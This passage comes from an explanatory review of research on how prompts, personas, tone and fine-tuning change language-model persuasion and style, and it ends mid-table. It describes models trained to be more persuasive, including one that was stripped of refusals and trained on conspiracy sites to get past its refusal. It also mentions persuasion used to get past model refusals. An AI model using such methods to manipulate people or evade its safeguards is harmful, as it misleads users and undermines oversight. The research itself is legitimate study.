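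Emotional prompts produced higher scores than rational prompts in nearly every word category meant to indicate rational argument. The researchers call this a paradox and infer that emotional prompts can still produce complex rational arguments. A simpler explanation is that the categories do not measure rational argument. They include absolute words such as "never", words for what could or should be, and words about certainty and memory. "You would never forget it, and you know it could have been your daughter" contains plenty of these but offers no evidence. Words about causes seem closer to reasoning, and their use mostly matched the instruction. Only two Llama models used more of them with emotional prompts, while the others used more with the rational or baseline prompt.

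### Eight approaches in political conversations

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how different prompts given to a model affect the people who talk with it. Across three experiments, 76,977 UK adults rated their agreement with political statements on a scale from 0 to 100. Most then talked with one of 19 models instructed to change their view, and everyone rated their agreement again.

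The researchers assigned one of eight prompts to each conversation at random. The basic prompt told the model only to be as persuasive as possible. Six prompts named a strategy:

- presenting facts and evidence
- telling stories
- showing that other people agree
- appealing to the listener's moral values
- drawing out the listener's views before arguing
- using the rhetoric of parliamentary debates

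The eighth described all six and let the model choose.

The prompt asking for facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.60 points relative to people who had no persuasive conversation, compared with 8.34 points for the basic prompt. The prompts asking for moral appeals or for listening first did worse than the basic prompt, so naming a strategy does not always help.

The most visible change in the messages was the number of factual claims. When prompted to use facts and evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other prompts. A fact-checking model rated 62 percent of these claims accurate, compared with 78 percent under the other prompts. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with an average increase of 0.30 points in persuasion. The correlation between claims and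 persuasion was 0.76, but its strength is very uncertain because the 95 percent interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99.

A reply with 25 claims reads differently from one with 10, but the difference is at least as much in content as in style. Hackenburg and colleagues concentrate on the number and accuracy of claims, so it is unclear how closely models followed the other strategies. A storytelling prompt could fail to persuade because stories do not work on that issue, or because the model told few stories.

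### What models choose without a named strategy

Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, looked at which persuasion strategies models use when none is assigned. They asked four models to convince another model of something false, for example that the writer Eugen Roth worked in Paris instead of Munich. GPT-4o then sorted the messages into eleven psychological strategies, plus "no strategy" and "other". Llama-3.1-8B relied on argument quality in 71 percent of its messages. Flattery was the most common strategy for Qwen-2.5-7B (26 percent of messages) and Falcon-3-7B (29 percent).

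The strategies the models preferred were not always effective. When the researchers told each model which strategy to use and had it argue with itself, flattery succeeded less often than an instruction that named no strategy. Fluency, which means making a message easy to read and absorb, raised the success rate of all four models. The effect of other strategies depended on the model. Scarcity raised Llama's success rate from 29 to 42 percent, but raised Qwen's and Falcon's by less than two percentage points.

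The researchers then used DPO to train the three smaller models to choose better strategies. For each of 3,000 false claims, they sampled pairs of messages in which the preferred message had convinced the listener and the rejected one had failed. They discarded claims for which every message had the same outcome.

The table shows the results on new claims when the prompt named no strategy. The effective number of strategies (the inverse Simpson index) is calculated from the paper's message counts because some of its printed percentages are wrong.

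| Model | Effective strategies before training | After | Success rate before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.9 | 2.1 | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 5.7 | 6.6 | 44.4% | 40.8% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 5.9 | 7.3 | 68.1% | 69.6% |

Ju and colleagues describe the untrained models as repetitive, but this fits Llama much better than Qwen or Falcon. GPT-4o, which they did not train, used an effective number of 6.1 strategies. After training, Qwen and Falcon used a somewhat wider range, while Llama still relied on argument quality in 67 percent of its messages. When the prompt named no strategy, success rates barely rose in two models and fell in the third. The gains were larger when the prompt named one, with Llama's success rate using flattery rising from 21 to 34 percent. The listeners were also models, so none of these rates predict how people would respond.

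### Training a model to be more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues compared prompting with two kinds of post-training meant to make models more persuasive. For the first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they trained Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment. For the second, they trained a reward model to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, the Llama model wrote at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This second method selects among the model's replies without changing how the model writes them.

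Selecting messages with the reward model made the Llama models 2.32 points more persuasive, almost the same as the 2.29-point gain from the prompt for facts and evidence across the experiments. SFT added 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant. Neither method changed the messages much. Selection added about one factual claim per conversation and slightly reduced accuracy, while SFT made the claims more accurate.

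The reward model helped much less with models that companies had already trained extensively, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, adding an average of 0.63 points. The researchers suggest that such models give more consistent replies, so the best and worst of a dozen attempts differ less. If so, company training may reduce the variety of replies to a single prompt. Such training can also change persuasiveness considerably. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, a larger difference than any prompt produced on average.

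Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, found a clear benefit from SFT. They started with a version of Llama-3.1-8B that another developer had modified to refuse fewer requests. It still refused the instruction to be more persuasive, so they trained it on conspiracy websites. They then trained it on persuasive arguments, and finally used a relative of DPO to favour the more persuasive of two arguments for the same claim. They had 835 people in the US read texts on ten political issues. Each person read neutral texts, texts by GPT-4, or texts by one of the three trained versions.

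Opinions shifted by an average of 0.103 with the conspiracy-trained model, 0.178 after SFT on persuasive arguments and 0.185 after preference training. The gain from SFT was 0.30 standard deviations, while the further gain from preference training was 0.03 and not significant. GPT-4 had a persuasive prompt and information about each reader, but its texts shifted opinions no more than the neutral texts did.

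The two SFT results may be compatible. Hackenburg and colleagues started with models that could already hold persuasive conversations, so SFT had less room to improve them. Dalmiere and colleagues started with a model that had just been trained to imitate conspiracy websites, and part of their gain may come from restoring its ability to write an orderly argument. They did not test SFT without the conspiracy training or preregister the study. Their results concern readers' opinions, so they do not show how the rhetoric changed.

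### Who is speaking, and to whom

A role can change how persuasive a model's wording is even when the user does not ask for persuasion. Pauli and colleagues (2024) told Llama 3 in the system prompt that it was a journalist for either a tabloid or a scientific magazine, then asked it to paraphrase the same texts. The tabloid journalist's paraphrases were typically more persuasive than the originals, while the default assistant's were less persuasive. The same difference between the two journalists appeared when the prompt asked for more or less persuasive language. When the role was a right-wing politician, the paraphrases were more persuasive the more extreme the politician was. These results come from one model and measure only how persuasive the text was, not whether the tabloid journalist and the extreme politician persuaded in different ways.

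Models use different kinds of rhetoric depending on how the prompt describes the listener. In *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in the listener's gender, such as a request to persuade "my female coworker" or "my male coworker" to swap shifts. They tested 13 models on 150 requests for personal messages, and also tested ten of those models on political arguments. GPT-4o compared the two replies in each pair on 19 aspects of persuasive language, with the replies presented in both orders.

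All the models showed similar differences. Messages to women were warmer, more polite and more emotional, and emphasised the relationship more, while messages to men were more direct and relied more on logic and achievement. When asked to persuade a sibling to learn a language with the user, Llama 3.3 wrote to the brother that it could be "a game-changer for our careers" and to the sister about spending quality time together. The pattern also held in 15 other languages, though the researchers tested only GPT-5 mini in these.

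Several checks support the result. A second judge, from a different developer, gave similar scores, and replacing gendered words with neutral ones made almost no difference. In a simpler comparison of replies from one model, people also found the messages to women warmer and those to men more assertive. The study used only one reply per prompt, but chance would not produce differences in the same direction across so many pairs, so the listener's gender evidently affects the style. This does not show that models have a wide range of styles, since stereotypes may limit them to a warm one and a brisk one.

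The user's motive had a less consistent effect. The researchers gave each request a reason, introduced by "because" to suggest honest intentions or "pretending that" to suggest dishonest ones. Dishonest requests generally produced more playful and emotional messages, and honest ones more formal messages, but some models showed no difference.

### How much comes from the instruction

*Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) compares model replies written with and without an instruction to persuade, using 6,000 simulated conversations. The researchers took 40 questions from Reddit forums on marketing, politics, mental health and general explanations. A model played the user in one of 15 styles, such as arguing, venting or telling anecdotes, and five models wrote the assistant's replies. Some prompts asked only for the assistant's next reply, while others also told the model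 to convince the user that its answer was correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled up to three persuasive techniques in each reply, from a list of 40.

Without a persuasion instruction, 7,654 of 7,657 replies contained at least one of the 40 listed techniques. The list includes step-by-step explanations as "logical appeals", so a reply can contain a technique without trying to win anyone over. Logical appeals were the most common technique, appearing in 68.9 percent of the replies, followed by framing, or presenting the facts in a particular light, at 34.3 percent. Of the 40 techniques, 35 appeared at least once, but most were rare.

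The persuasion instruction mainly strengthened these habits. Logical appeals rose to 77.4 percent of replies and framing to about 53 percent. Encouragement to reflect on the question fell from about 21 percent to 3.7 percent, so the replies guided users towards a conclusion instead of helping them reach their own. The study used the same labels to measure the effects of topic, model and user style, so the effects can be roughly compared. For each factor, the table gives the largest increase in a single technique that Poungpeth and colleagues mention. For topic, user style and model, the increase is relative to the overall average without a persuasion instruction.

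| Factor | Technique | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Encouragement, in mental health conversations | 33.5 |
| Persuasion instruction | Framing, across all models | 18.4 |
| User's style | Compliments, when the user told an anecdote | 16.4 |
| Model | Positive emotional appeals, from Qwen3 | 11.1 |

Topic had the largest effect, partly because users' needs differed by topic. Someone who describes depression needs encouragement more than someone who asks about gluten. The largest change due to user style was bigger than the largest difference between models, although the researchers emphasise that models differed substantially and that user style made little difference. The most common technique stayed the same across all 15 styles. The number of techniques per reply also varied little, partly because the labelling allowed at most three.

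The instruction to persuade raised the use of at least one technique by more than 20 points in four of the five models (all except Qwen3). The prompt also told the model to act as an expert in simplifying complex information, which may explain some of the changes. Gemini labelled the techniques, and its precision on a test set labelled by experts was 58 percent, so about two in five of its labels there were wrong.

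Haase and colleagues measured how much of the variation in creative tasks came from the prompt, the model and repeated replies. None of the persuasion studies does this, so the instruction's exact share is unknown. A general instruction to be persuasive seems to add little variety, because it makes models do more of what they already do. Prompts that specify emotional arguments, factual evidence or a particular listener change the rhetoric more clearly. Much of the variety therefore comes from these added details, some of which, such as "use emotional arguments", are close to ordinary style instructions.

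## Prompts that try to persuade the model

Someone who wants a short answer can write "Answer briefly." They can also use persuasive framing, which means giving the model a reason, for example that a study found short answers easier to follow or that their kitchen is flooding. This framing matters to the variety claim only if it changes the reply more than a plain instruction would. Few experiments allow that comparison, because most persuasive prompts also contain an instruction.

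### A search for prompts that shorten reasoning

In *Merlin's Whisper*, Xia, Du and colleagues (2025) tried to persuade reasoning models to write less. These models write out their reasoning before they answer, often at far greater length than the problem needs. One question was how many people John loses to if he arm-wrestles 20 and beats 80 percent of them. Qwen3-32B used 563 tokens, many of them to recheck the sum. When the researchers added a claim that an MIT study had found concise explanations almost as effective as long ones, and asked for the briefest possible answer, the model used 59 tokens and still got the answer right.

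The researchers automated the search for such additions with a method they call Whisper. It needs only the model's replies, so it also works on commercial models whose internals are secret.

1. GPT-4o writes ten candidate prompts of each kind, working from a definition and a few examples. There are four kinds: psychological prompts (emotional appeals and threats), evidence, role-play and detailed instructions. For the evidence prompts, the researchers tell GPT-4o to make up credible-looking studies and figures.
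2. The target model solves 100 maths problems with each candidate added to the usual instruction to reason step by step.
3. Whisper discards candidates that reduce accuracy by more than a set tolerance and ranks the rest by the average length of the response, including the working.
4. The five best candidates go back to GPT-4o as examples for the next round. After three rounds, Whisper selects the prompt with the shortest responses among those that kept accuracy up.

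Xia and colleagues then tested the selected prompts on other problems. The table shows the average token count and accuracy for two of the models on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems.

| Added to the usual instruction | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,715 tokens, 92.0% | 1,568 tokens, 95.9% |
| "Be concise." | 1,482 tokens, 91.3% | 1,004 tokens, 96.1% |
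| At most five words per step | 1,101 tokens, 90.2% | 698 tokens, 96.3% |
| Prompt found by GEPA | 1,045 tokens, 89.8% | 751 tokens, 95.8% |
| Prompt selected by Whisper | 624 tokens, 91.4% | 440 tokens, 96.1% |

GEPA is another automated method, in which a language model reviews how a prompt performed and rewrites it. Whisper's prompts did better than GEPA's on both models, and on the DeepSeek model they shortened responses by almost two-thirds while accuracy fell by 0.6 percentage points. The reduction was much smaller on hard problems such as those from the AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students, where the same model's responses went from 11,015 tokens to 10,210. Across four sets of problems, the average reduction was 20 percent for the DeepSeek model and 37 percent for Qwen3-14B.

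The effect extends beyond the 100 problems used in the search. Prompts selected on maths also cut Qwen3-14B's responses to graduate-level science questions from 7,121 tokens to 3,118. On a set of competition maths problems, Whisper reduced token use by 46 percent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 50 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Whether persuasion caused the saving

The selected prompts clearly work, but "Be concise" is a weak alternative to compare them with. On Qwen3-14B, the plain rule of five words per step achieved about three-quarters of Whisper's saving on GSM8K with no loss of accuracy. On the DeepSeek model, it achieved a little over half, and accuracy fell by 1.8 points. A longer or more precise instruction might have closed more of the gap.

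The selected prompt was also the best of more than a hundred candidates, whereas "Be concise" was a single untuned phrase. GEPA is a fairer comparison because it also searches for prompts, and Xia and colleagues take Whisper's lead over it as evidence that varied persuasion helps. However, the two methods also differ in how they search and in the examples they start from, and either difference could explain the lead.

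Every example prompt in the paper asks for brevity. One threat begins "Keep your reply short and accurate" and then warns of a forced downgrade to GPT-2. An emotional prompt asks for the shortest accurate answer on behalf of a refugee child who understands only very short sentences. The evidence prompts also specify a length. One cites solutions "under 60 words" by an invented New York University researcher. A model might therefore respond to the stated length rather than to the mention of a researcher.

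The paper's comparison between kinds of prompt is more informative than its comparison with GEPA, because all the kinds went through the same search. On Qwen3-14B, evidence prompts worked best, and the top four used 63 to 65 percent of the default number of tokens. Evidence prompts also worked best on the other Qwen3 models. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the best detailed instruction did about as well as the best threat, role-play or evidence prompt, all at 78 to 80 percent, and only emotional appeals fell outside that range. The top candidates for the DeepSeek model in the table included a prompt citing an invented study, the prompt about the refugee child and a plain instruction to "simulate ultra-compact communication".

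Persuasion was therefore unnecessary on the DeepSeek models, where a good instruction worked about as well. On Qwen3, the invented study may have shortened responses beyond what the instructions did. A test would be to delete the study, keep "under 60 words" and the request for brevity, and see whether responses grew longer. Xia and colleagues do not report such a test.

Even a positive result would be little evidence of variety in style, because Whisper selects only for brevity. For example, a threat and a plea that both produce a 600-token solution have not produced two different styles. Most of what Whisper removes is also working that the user may never read.

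### Politeness and the length of replies

Changing one feature of a prompt at a time has much smaller effects. In *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption*, Alavi, Nozari and Luangrath (2025) took real requests to ChatGPT and had GPT-4-Turbo rewrite each one, adding politeness if it was missing and removing it if it was present, without changing the meaning. For example, "Write a critique of the Hundred cricket format" became "Could you please write a critique of the Hundred cricket format?" They kept 15,961 pairs whose two versions differed by no more than five tokens and gave both versions to GPT-4-Turbo.

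Replies to polite requests were about 14 tokens shorter after adjustment for request length, or roughly 3 percent of the average reply of about 490 tokens. Politeness and request length together explained less than 1 percent of the variation in reply length. The effect on length is real for this model but too small for readers to notice. When 401 people rated the quality of replies from 20 of the pairs, the average was 5.26 out of 7 for replies to polite requests and 5.37 for the others, a difference well within chance.

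Other studies report far larger effects, but they change more than politeness. For *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue*, Elsweiler, Elsweiler and Ziegner (2026) simulated 18,000 conversations in which one model played a cook following a recipe and another played the assistant. They based four user types on 30 real conversations and added a fifth, impolite type. With Llama-3.1-8B as the assistant, users who asked engaged questions received 70 words per recipe step, and users who typed things like "next" received 43. The number of separate facts rose less, from 1.87 to 2.26 per step, so the longer replies used more words per fact.

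Engaged and terse users differ in what they ask as well as how they ask it. The researchers counted words per recipe step, and a user could ask up to two questions about each step, so some of the extra words may be answers to extra questions. Reply length did not consistently rise or fall with politeness. All three models tested gave longer replies to impolite users than to moderately polite ones, but shorter replies than they gave to extremely polite users.

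*Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026) has a problem similar to Whisper's. The study placed one of seven openings before each of 570 multiple-choice questions, on subjects from chemistry to business ethics. The openings were similar in length and ranged from flattery to threats. A system prompt told the four models to show their reasoning. The table gives the average output in tokens for two of the models, and any request in the opening related to length.

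| Tone | Request in the opening | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | None | 291 | 1,943 |
| Very polite | None | 286 | 1,979 |
| Polite | Evaluate the question carefully | 277 | 2,195 |
| Neutral | Give a single letter | 270 | 1,222 |
| Rude | Give no extra text | 223 | 1,652 |
| Very rude | Answer now, without useless commentary | 261 | 1,822 |
| Threatening | Answer instantly | 261 | 1,605 |

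Kumar and Dobariya attribute the differences to tone, but the requests in the openings explain them at least as well. In both of these models and in GPT-5-nano, every opening that asked for a short or immediate answer produced less text than every opening that did not. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, the threat was the only exception to this pattern. Flash Lite wrote least after the neutral opening, which asked for a single letter, and most after the one that asked for care. Each tone also had only one wording, so even without these requests the study could not have separated the effect of rudeness in general from the effect of one rude sentence.

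### Tone, emotion and accuracy

Much of the interest in rude and emotional prompts comes from the idea that they make models more accurate, which the larger studies mostly do not support. Accuracy is not style, but the idea has encouraged people to treat emotional wording as a powerful way to change how models respond.

In 2025, Dobariya and Kumar reported that GPT-4o answered 84.8 percent of 50 questions correctly when the prompt was very rude and 80.8 percent when it was very polite, a difference of two questions. *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2026) repeated the test on the same 50 questions, and the gap shrank to 0.4 points. The paper also tested 570 questions in seven tones. GPT-4o's accuracy varied by 2 points across the tones and was lowest with threats, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's varied by 1.3 points and was highest with threats.

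The scores of two smaller models varied much more. GPT-5-nano scored 82.4 percent with neutral prompts and 71.2 percent with threats, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 73.0 percent with polite prompts and 60.5 percent with flattery. These gaps are too large to dismiss as chance. However, in the study of output length, the same researchers told the models to show their reasoning, and neither model's score varied by more than 3 points. The two studies used different openings, so the written reasoning may not be the only cause of the smaller variation, but how sensitive these models are evidently depends on the set-up.

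*Does Tone Change the Answer?* (Cai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout on six subjects, asking each question ten times in each of three tones. Very rude prompts scored lower than neutral or very polite ones in 27 of 36 comparisons and higher in five, usually by a point or two. Of all 54 comparisons between tones, four were statistically significant, all in philosophy or law. About three would be expected by chance, and the researchers did not correct for this. When they pooled the subjects into sciences and humanities, three of 18 comparisons were significant, all with differences of 2 points or less. On this evidence, rudeness plausibly lowers scores slightly and is unlikely to raise them.

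Adding emotion to prompts has been no more dependable than adding rudeness. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) placed short sentences expressing happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise before questions from six benchmarks. Most changes in accuracy were close to zero. On GSM8K, DeepSeek scored 95.0 percent without emotion and between 94.6 and 95.4 percent with it. Paraphrasing the question itself did much more harm, lowering some models' accuracy by more than 7 points.

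Two other checks support this null result. On medical questions, "I am extremely angry" had little more effect than "I am angry", so weak wording probably doesn't explain the lack of effect. Sentences written by people also gave much the same results as those written by GPT-4o. Accuracy varied more on a benchmark about everyday social situations, but even there no emotion helped consistently across models.

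Zhao and colleagues then trained a small program to choose an emotion for each question, which did better than using one emotion throughout. They suggest that emotional wording carries a weak signal that depends on the question. The comparison does not show how much of the gain is due to emotion, because choosing among six unemotional sentences for each question might help too.

Polite prompts also have inconsistent effects on broader measures of quality. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) covers five models in English, Hindi and Spanish and reports that polite prompts raised average response quality by up to 11 percent, but not in every language or model.

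Nearly all of these accuracy tests used questions with a single correct answer, and some allowed the model to reply only with a letter, which has no tone. The tests therefore cannot show whether an angry user gets a soothing reply or a frightened one gets a gentler one. Zhao and colleagues say that larger effects may appear in open-ended writing. In Poungpeth and colleagues' simulated conversations, models gave more compliments to users who told anecdotes, which hints at such an effect. But no experiment described here compares the tone of replies to an emotional prompt with that of replies to a plain request for warmth.

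### When the position changes instead

*ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly* (Bardol, 2025) describes GPT-4 as responding to the emotional tone of prompts, but the model could simply have been agreeing with the user. Bardol put 52 questions to GPT-4 in neutral, positive and negative versions. The neutral version of one was "Does coffee improve concentration?" The positive version said that it obviously does and the negative version called the idea dubious, so the versions differed in the opinion they expressed. GPT-4 then rated whether its own answer was affirmative, negative or neutral, which is a rating of the answer's position. Half of the answers to positive versions were affirmative, compared with 15 percent for neutral versions. The study also used only one reply per prompt.

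Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, studied models' positions directly. They asked a model a question, let it debate the question with another model for ten rounds, and asked again. The questions were moral dilemmas and requests that one model had accepted and another had refused. (People have also used persuasion to get models past their refusals.) They recorded the model's stated belief, which is its choice between two opposing statements, and its behaviour, which is an action that implies a position, such as booking a vegan restaurant.

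| Model | Stated beliefs changed after debate | Behaviours changed after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% |

"Belief" here means only what the model says or does when asked. The two measures often give different results. Claude, for example, changed its actions more often than its statements. Some answers would change if the researchers just asked twice, especially on questions where models already disagree, so the debate may not have caused every change in the table.

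None of these figures measures style. A model can reverse its recommendation without changing its tone, as with the washing machine. With Whisper's prompts, the model gives the same answer to a maths problem but in far fewer words. A study that scored only whether replies differed would count both changes as variety.

A model's stated positions can also shift when nobody is arguing with it. Geng and colleagues had models read long political texts, then asked them about policies such as gun control. Grok 4 changed 27.2 percent of its stated beliefs and GPT-5 changed 13.5 percent, usually towards the politics of the text. When GPT-5 researched the topics on the web, which left mostly short excerpts and summaries in its context, it changed only 1.7 percent. Hiding the sentences most relevant to each policy did not consistently weaken the effect. The researchers conclude that a text's general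 slant matters more than its specific arguments, although their method of finding relevant sentences may have missed some.

They also compared five kinds of persuasion, in which one model argued to another using facts, social norms, moral values, empathy or the views of high-status people. GPT-5 changed more of its stated beliefs after each kind than after open debate, ranging from 60.8 percent of them with moral values to 72.7 percent with facts. The two open-weight models, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS, changed about as many as after debate or slightly fewer. The kind of persuasion made no significant difference to the behaviour of GPT-5 or Claude. Being argued with seems to matter more than whether the argument relies on evidence, emotion or authority. However, every condition involved persuasion, so the results cannot show how often a model would have switched sides if the other model had simply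 asked it to.

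## Role prompts, one at a time and in large sets

A user who types "Answer as a retired repairman" expects the model's tone, length and vocabulary to change, even though the prompt mentions none of them. Single roles do change a model's style, but the effect depends on how the prompt introduces the role and how developers trained the model. The evidence that a large set of roles produces an equally large set of styles is much weaker.

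### Expert roles

Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 questions in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. Some asked for advice, for example about chest pain on the stairs, and others for an explanation, such as how higher interest rates reduce inflation. The model answered each question four times: once with no role, once with a one-line role such as "You are an experienced cardiologist", and once with each of two detailed role prompts from a library of 38. A program picked one of the two detailed prompts by its similarity to the question, and Gemini Flash picked the other from a shortlist. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the replies from 1 to 5 on six qualities and was not shown which prompt had produced each reply.

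| Prompt | Depth of expertise | Clarity | Average of all six scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.39 |
| One-line role | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.37 |
| Detailed role, picked by similarity | 3.90 | 4.51 | 4.35 |
| Detailed role, picked by Gemini Flash | 3.92 | 4.55 | 4.38 |

The average hardly changes because the gain in depth largely offsets the loss of clarity. Replies with the detailed roles were also substantially longer and had more caveats, specialist terms and structured recommendations. With the role picked by Gemini Flash, replies suited people seeking advice slightly better than replies with no role (4.40 against 4.38), but they suited people seeking an explanation less well (4.32 against 4.44).

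The researchers wrote the detailed prompts to encourage professional terminology, so those prompts are partly style instructions. The one-line role prompt gives no style instruction, yet it produced about two-thirds of their gain in depth and half of their loss of clarity. The judge may have mistaken length for depth, and only one model wrote the answers, but naming a profession evidently changes how this model writes.

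However, that is a single change towards longer and more technical prose, averaged over all the roles. Xiao and colleagues did not compare the roles with one another, so their cardiologist and economist may well write in the same professional style.

### Labels, names and interviews

The wording of a role prompt can matter as much as the role. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, collected the ways researchers ask models to speak as members of a demographic group. Some prompts name the group ("a Hispanic woman"), some fill in a form ("a person of gender 'female'"), and some only imply it through a title and surname ("Ms. Garcia"). The prompt can assign the role directly, ask the model to think of such a person, or give the details as interview questions and answers. Combining these choices gave nine types of prompt. The researchers used them to have five open-weight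 models write self-descriptions and social media bios for 15 groups.

The researchers counted "marked" words, which appear significantly more often for one group than for White or male personas. These included "resilience" and "strength" for Black personas, and "vibrant" and "proud" for Hispanic women. Surnames and the interview format produced the fewest marked words in all five models and, in most of them, also made self-descriptions within the same group more varied. When an English prompt asked OLMo-2-32B to think of a person explicitly labelled Hispanic, 98.8 percent of the self-descriptions were not in English. With surnames or the interview format, all were in English.

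An explicit label therefore makes groups easier to tell apart, which would look like more variety in a simple comparison between prompts. But much of that difference is one stereotype repeated across replies, so the label can narrow the range of styles within a group. The evidence is firmer for the interview format than for surnames, because Lutz and colleagues used ten surnames per group, and some of the extra variety may come from using ten different prompts.

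Larger models did no better. Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B produced the most marked words and the least varied self-descriptions, while OLMo-2-7B, the smallest model in the study, did best on both measures.

### When training on right answers weakens a role

*PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) examines how post-training affects a model's response to roles. It focuses on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the final answer, to a maths problem for example, and the reward depends only on whether that answer is correct. Training can still favour some styles, even though style does not affect the reward directly, because they lead to right answers more often than others.

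Oh and colleagues describe this with a simplified model. After training, the probability of a style is proportional to

earlier probability × [1 + (e^(1/β) − 1) × μ]

Here μ is the probability that the original model answers correctly when it writes in that style, and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. Suppose a model writes half its replies in a childlike style, with 20 percent correct, and half in a textbook style, with 80 percent correct. If e^(1/β) is 11, the brackets come to 3 for the childlike style and 9 for the textbook style, so training raises the textbook share from 50 to 75 percent. With a very small β the share would approach 80 percent, and only a style that never leads to a right answer would disappear completely.

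The first evidence for this is weak. When Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B were given a kindergartener persona, an LLM judge found the Llama model more childlike in 50.2 percent of comparisons and less childlike in 33.0 percent. Only Qwen3-32B had this kind of training, but the two models differ in many other ways.

In a controlled experiment, every version started from Llama-3.1-8B and trained on the same school maths problems. The proposed remedy, PerMix-RLVR, puts a randomly chosen persona in the system prompt of each training problem and keeps the reward for correct answers, so the model practises answering correctly in many voices as well as its default one. The table gives each version's score for staying in character on PersonaGym, a role-play benchmark, and its accuracy on harder maths problems under the worst and best of 16 personas not used in training.

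| Training | Staying in character | Accuracy, worst persona | Accuracy, best persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.19 | 28.6% | 46.0% |
| SFT on ordinary solutions | 2.53 | 30.3% | 37.2% |
| SFT on solutions rewritten in the persona's voice | 3.31 | 24.8% | 41.2% |
| RL on correct answers | 3.06 | 34.0% | 49.6% |
| The same RL with mixed personas (PerMix-RLVR) | 3.41 | 41.0% | 48.6% |

The remedy worked on both counts, but the problem it solves looks small here. RL alone lowered the role-play score by only 0.13, while SFT on ordinary solutions lowered it by 0.66. The drop may come more from training without personas than from the kind of reward. In a further test, adding personas to the SFT prompts while keeping the same solutions raised the score from 2.53 to 2.88.

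The formula helps explain why accuracy depends less on the persona after PerMix-RLVR. But nothing in the reward favours staying in character, so the formula does not explain why the role-play score rose above the original model's.

### A thousand personas at once

*The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested many roles together, using 1,144 personas with 26 attributes each, including age, country, occupation, politics, hobbies and medical history. Each persona also had a low, neutral or high level of the "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion. The researchers drew 2,000 combinations at random and discarded 856 that were incomplete or contradictory, such as a five-year-old accountant. They deliberately kept unusual but consistent ones, such as a neurotic and disagreeable accountant.

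Eight models, four general-purpose and four with extra training for role-play, played every persona in three tasks: a personality questionnaire with 44 statements, ratings of 131 moral dilemmas, and written self-introductions. The researchers compared the personas' questionnaire answers with those of 2,058 people in the United States who had answered as themselves. They made no human comparison for the other two tasks.

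Each set of 44 answers can be treated as a point in a 44-dimensional space, where people who answer alike are close together. Three measures describe how the simulated personas are spread through that space.

The first is coverage, the share of the human area that the personas reach:

Coverage = (1 ÷ N) × Σ 1[distance from person j to the nearest persona ≤ rₖ(j)]

The sum runs over all N people, and 1[…] equals 1 when the condition is true and 0 when it is false. The radius rₖ(j) is the distance from person j to the k-th nearest other person. In effect, the researchers draw a circle with this radius around each person and count the circles that contain at least one persona. The human sample scores 1.00 by definition.

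The Hopkins statistic measures clustering:

H = A ÷ (A + B)

The researchers calculate A by picking random spots on the map and adding up the distances from each to the nearest persona. They calculate B by picking the same number of personas and adding up the distances from each to its nearest neighbour. If the personas were houses scattered at random over a plain, the average distance to the nearest house would be about the same from a random spot as from another house, and H would be about 0.5. If the houses were clustered in villages, the average distance might be 9 kilometres from a random spot and 1 kilometre from another house, giving an H of 0.9. Houses on a regular grid would give an H below 0.5.

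Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) estimates how many independent ways the personas differ from those around them:

LID = −1 ÷ [the average of ln(r₁ ÷ rₖ), ln(r₂ ÷ rₖ), …, ln(rₖ₋₁ ÷ rₖ)]

Here r₁ is the distance from a persona to its nearest neighbour, r₂ the distance to the second nearest, and so on up to rₖ. On a line, neighbours are roughly evenly spaced. A space with many dimensions has far more room further out, so the nearest neighbours are all almost equally distant. With k = 3, distances of 1, 2 and 3 give an LID of 1.3, while 2.6, 2.8 and 3 give 9.4. LID is needed because a population can have high coverage with very little complexity. In one illustration, a single line winding across the map has a coverage of 0.89.

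### What the questionnaire showed

The table also includes two measures of how questionnaire scores relate to the assigned traits. Fidelity is the rank correlation between the personas' assigned trait levels and their scores for those traits. The trait gap is Cohen's d, the difference between the average scores of "high" and "low" personas divided by the typical spread within those groups.

| | Coverage | Hopkins | LID | Fidelity | Trait gap |
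|---|---|---|---|---|---|
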